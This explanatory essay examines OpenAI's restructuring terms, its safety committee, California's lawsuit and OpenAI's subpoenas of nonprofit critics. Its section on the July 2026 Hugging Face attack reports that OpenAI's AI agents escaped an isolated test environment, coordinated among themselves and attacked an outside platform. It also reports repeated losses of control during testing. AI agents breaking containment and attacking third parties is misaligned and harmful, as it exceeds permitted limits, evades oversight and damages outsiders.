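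All of this assumes that the nonprofit's directors will sometimes disagree with the PBC's, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. The memorandum required only two nonprofit directors who are not on the PBC's board, and gave OpenAI a year to appoint the second. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which advocates grade OpenAI's compliance, noted that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

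Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety and security committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said the company did not push back. The testimony did not establish what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted, but the committee has some real power, since it has twice held up a release.

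### Safety without the power to cancel shares

The most important safety term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues." This restores much of the duty that Encode feared would disappear, and it is more explicit than anything Encode could find in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

The safety and security committee also stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter may attend all PBC board meetings but may not sit on the board. The Not For Private Gain campaign counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and judged the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

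Two of Encode's objections remain largely unanswered. Halting a release costs investors money but leaves their shares intact, so it is a much weaker tool than canceling equity. The stop-and-assist commitment survives in the charter, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking whether OpenAI stood by it and had done anything to prepare for carrying it out. The campaign also pointed out that OpenAI had never publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. The usual balancing applies to decisions that don't.

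### The Hugging Face attack

The terms had been in force for nine months when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

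Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

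OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Bonta's stated legal basis for the case is California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not the 2025 commitments. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum, though he did file in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes about its terms. The Unfair Competition Law offers him penalties of $2,500 per violation, while the memorandum has none, and he is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations.

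The mission-only rule would also have been awkward to use, because it binds directors. Not For Private Gain found that on June 27, weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required." That was plainly a safety decision, but to show a breach of the rule, Bonta would probably need evidence that directors had considered the matter and given weight to something other than the mission. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier failures.

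The allegations still bear on the agreement. The complaint describes a company that put growth and speed ahead of safety, which the mission-only rule was supposed to prevent at board level. In the memorandum, OpenAI also promised regular meetings with Bonta's office and "timely information about its operations." A year later, his office accused the company of stonewalling his investigation and answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

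## Were the objectors working with Musk?

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind much of the opposition to its conversion, and it had some grounds to investigate. On February 10, 2025, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The Hill (2026) reported that he promised to withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted the conversion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said, "OpenAI is not for sale."

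The offer could cause OpenAI trouble even if nobody expected it to succeed. It came to about 62% of the company's October 2024 valuation, so the attorneys general could have used it as a benchmark for what OpenAI owed the charity. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, calling the offer a "sham bid" and part of a campaign of press attacks, hostile posts and harassing legal claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the harassment claim go ahead that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025).

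The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for people who had helped Musk. A party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, or legally demand that they hand over relevant documents. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Meta. Only Meta has since been shown to have had direct contact with Musk.

### Nine demands for documents

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later posted the full list of demands. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the list.

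Six of the nine demands concerned Musk, his associates or the takeover bid. OpenAI wanted to know, for example, whether Musk had helped to found Encode, donated to it or coordinated its statements about OpenAI. Two of these demands also named Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The other three went much further:

- all of Encode's funding sources, with the amount and date of each contribution;
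- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it;
- all documents about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, or about its potential impact on OpenAI.

Encode had campaigned for SB 53, and the bill was still under debate when the subpoenas arrived. Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." In his view, OpenAI was using its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

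Kwon replied that Encode had put itself into the lawsuit by filing a brief, had not fully disclosed its funding, and should have expected a routine subpoena. He found it suspicious that a safety organization would side with Musk. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. *The Decoder*'s "OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions" quoted her complaint that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them.

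Siding with Musk is weak evidence of working for him. Encode supported only one of his four requests, for safety reasons that many others in the field shared. Musk's consent to the brief doesn't suggest collaboration either. Encode asked every party for consent, and a plaintiff has reason to welcome a brief that supports his side.

Kwon defended the SB 53 demand by saying that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that critics were focusing on one word. But the word "including" also made the demand broad. OpenAI asked for everything about SB 53, "including" anything that involved Musk, so the demand also covered documents with no connection to him. The demand about OpenAI's governance did not mention Musk.

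Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to harmonize it with other standards. Calvin disputed this, saying OpenAI had asked California's governor to waive the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government.

Campaigners have some legal protection from demands like these. One precedent thezvi cited was *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision about a campaign's internal communications. Once campaigners show that disclosure would discourage people from taking part, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and must tailor its request carefully. OpenAI would have struggled to meet that test for documents about SB 53, because it could have asked for only the documents that involved Musk.

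Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the subpoenas. He wrote in a personal capacity that they did not seem great, and said he was doing so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career." He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This plausibly explains the subpoenas' original wording, but not why Kwon, after seeing the complaints, defended them as routine instead of withdrawing the broadest demands.

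### The other critics

At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, whose coalition had petitioned Bonta, and Tyler Whitmer's group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Whitmer had signed Encode's brief as its lawyer, which connects his group to Encode but doesn't connect either of them to Musk.

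Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, pointed out that three of the groups had filed no brief in Musk's case, so Kwon's explanation for Encode did not apply to them. All three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had helped with one of those campaigns, but anyone can check his claim against the court filings. Kwon replied that the groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring and that this raised questions about their funding.

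Such a demand can harm a small group like The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted a list of all the group's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance. Johnston had promised confidentiality to some former OpenAI employees who talked to him. He said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, and that his group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said this was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

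Some of OpenAI's evidence for a connection was very thin. OpenAI suspected that Musk was linked to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, another of its critics, partly because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, this would have supported the claim that he was running a harassment campaign. So James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, went a little too far when he told Field that he found it "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit. He made a stronger point about the burden on the nonprofits, noting that even fighting a subpoena is expensive and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Encode, which had three full-time employees,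 found lawyers who worked for free.

### No ruling on Encode

No court is known to have ruled on whether Encode had to comply. Encode objected in writing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Under the federal rules, such an objection suspends the duty to hand over documents unless the other side gets a court order. Kwon later said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the period for gathering evidence had ended.

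Calvin and thezvi both cited a judge's criticism of OpenAI, but it concerned a different dispute. The court had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's takeover efforts, but reconsidered in August 2025, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was seeking. On August 29 a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence for the trial judge, ruled that further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta had to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The ruling suggests the court thought OpenAI was asking for too much, but it did not settle what OpenAI could ask of a nonprofit.

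### Did Musk's money reach Encode?

Page argued that OpenAI only had to read the funding statement in the brief to learn who was paying for Encode's effort. But the statement only rules out outside payments for the brief itself, not general donations that help keep Encode running. OpenAI therefore had a fair reason to ask whether Musk had donated to Encode, which it did in one of its nine demands.

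The closest documented link to Musk is through the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Encode* (2025) lists a 2024 grant of $250,000 for Encode's general support. That was a lot of money for such a small group. Musk is an adviser to the institute, as Forbes' *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits* (2025) noted, and he gave it money in its early years.

Still, this does not show that Musk paid for the brief. An adviser to a charity does not necessarily choose its grants, and no public evidence shows that Musk had any say in this one or that the institute passed his money on to Encode. Calvin's statement that Musk does not fund Encode is consistent with the grant. On the public evidence, it was reasonable for OpenAI to question Encode's ties to Musk, but it never found anything incriminating.

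### Zuckerberg's messages to Musk

Meta had an obvious interest in slowing OpenAI down. It was developing its own Llama models and spending heavily to catch up. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported Altman's claim that, by the summer of 2025, Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to recruit OpenAI's staff. It was less clear whether Meta had acted alone.

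Part of the answer is in private messages that became public in March 2026, which Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg texts Elon Musk* (2026) reproduced from the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. On December 13, 2024, the day after Meta wrote to Bonta, Zuckerberg gave Musk a "quick heads up" that Meta had sent a letter "supporting your lawsuit against OpenAI." He said that someone outside Meta had leaked it, that it would be public within the hour, and that he wanted Musk to hear about it from him. Musk replied "Ok." Zuckerberg then suggested a call in the next few days to discuss an idea, which he did not describe.

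So Meta's chief executive saw the letter as help for Musk's lawsuit, and he cared enough about Musk's reaction to tell him personally. But the messages do not show that Musk asked for the letter or helped to write it. If anything, they suggest that he did not, since he would hardly have needed to be told about a letter he had commissioned. Meta's lawyers could still have talked to Musk's lawyers beforehand, especially as Meta was endorsing Musk and Zilis as representatives of the public. The messages contain no sign of such talks, but they might not even if the talks had happened.

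The next exchange is from February 3, 2025, when Musk was running DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Zuckerberg wrote that his teams were ready to take down content that threatened DOGE's staff or exposed their personal details, and offered further help. Musk responded with a heart and asked whether Zuckerberg was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" (its intellectual property) with him and others. Zuckerberg asked whether Musk wanted to "discuss live," and Musk said he would call in the morning.

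The joint bid was therefore Musk's idea. A week later he and his fellow investors made their offer without Meta. According to Rogelberg, neither Meta nor Zuckerberg signed the letter of intent. Musk's invitation also came more than seven weeks after Meta's letter to Bonta, so it is poor evidence that Meta wrote the letter as part of a takeover plan.

### Meta's denial

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 for documents about Musk's bid. Meta objected, and in August OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply. Meta answered that its documents "can hold no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk," because it had not joined the bid.

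That reasoning was weak even then, since two companies can discuss a bid that only one of them makes. It looked worse after the messages showed that Zuckerberg had been willing to talk about the bid and had warned Musk that Meta's letter was about to become public. Neither amounts to a joint plan, but OpenAI had good reason to ask about both.

The written record also stops just before the discussion of the bid, and what Musk and Zuckerberg said to each other on the phone is not public. In the same dispute over evidence, Musk's side said it had few documents about the bid because the communications had been "primarily oral." OpenAI replied that this made it more important to question Musk and the other bidders under oath, according to NDTV's *Musk's Lawyers Ask US Judge To Block OpenAI*.

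Meta declined to comment when the messages came out. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* that Musk's lawyers had argued the messages had "nothing to do with Musk's claims" and that OpenAI wanted to use his association with Zuckerberg to turn people against him. The lawyers had a point about the trial, which was about what Altman had promised Musk years earlier, but the messages are more useful for judging Meta's letter.

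### OpenAI writes to the attorneys general

On April 6, 2026, three weeks before the trial, Kwon asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). He argued that Musk was trying to undermine the agreements the two officials had negotiated in October. Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reported that Kwon also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding.

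Kwon cited a *New Yorker* article published that day. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating 'Attacks'* quoted a passage in which the magazine reported that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he paid, had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. The passage supports OpenAI's complaint about Musk but does not mention Meta. The public case against Meta still rested mainly on a courtesy message and an invitation that Meta did not accept.

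Even a jointly planned letter to Bonta might have been legal. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors can generally petition the government together without violating US antitrust law, even if they want to hurt a rival, unless the petition is a sham. Bonta's earlier investigation makes it hard to call Meta's request baseless.

Bonta's office told Russell it was reviewing OpenAI's letter and declined to say more. Spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond. Like Meta in December 2024, OpenAI was now asking a public official to act against a competitor, and it had an equally clear interest in the outcome.

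### Motives and arguments

If Musk had secretly paid for Encode's brief, Encode would have misled the court, and the judge would have had good reason to treat the brief as advocacy for Musk rather than an independent view of the public interest. But the brief's account of Delaware law would have been just as accurate, and the judge could have checked it herself against the statute and OpenAI's charter.

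A motive matters more when readers have to take something on trust, such as an account of a private conversation or a selection of facts that may omit inconvenient ones. Amelia Martella, who directs Fordham University's Corporate Law Center, separated Musk's motive from the merits of his argument. She told Rogelberg that Musk might well be right that the restructuring was bad for humanity, and that he was probably also trying to control all the successful AI companies.

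Most of Meta's letter can be checked in the same way as Encode's brief. A charity's assets may not be used for private gain, regardless of who points this out, and Bonta could test Meta's prediction about other startups with some arithmetic. But to accept Meta's endorsement of Musk, Bonta would have had to rely on its judgment that Musk would represent Californians fairly. Meta had a commercial reason to want Musk's lawsuit to succeed, so its judgment on this deserved very little weight. Its request for a pause on all OpenAI's for-profit activity deserved similar suspicion.
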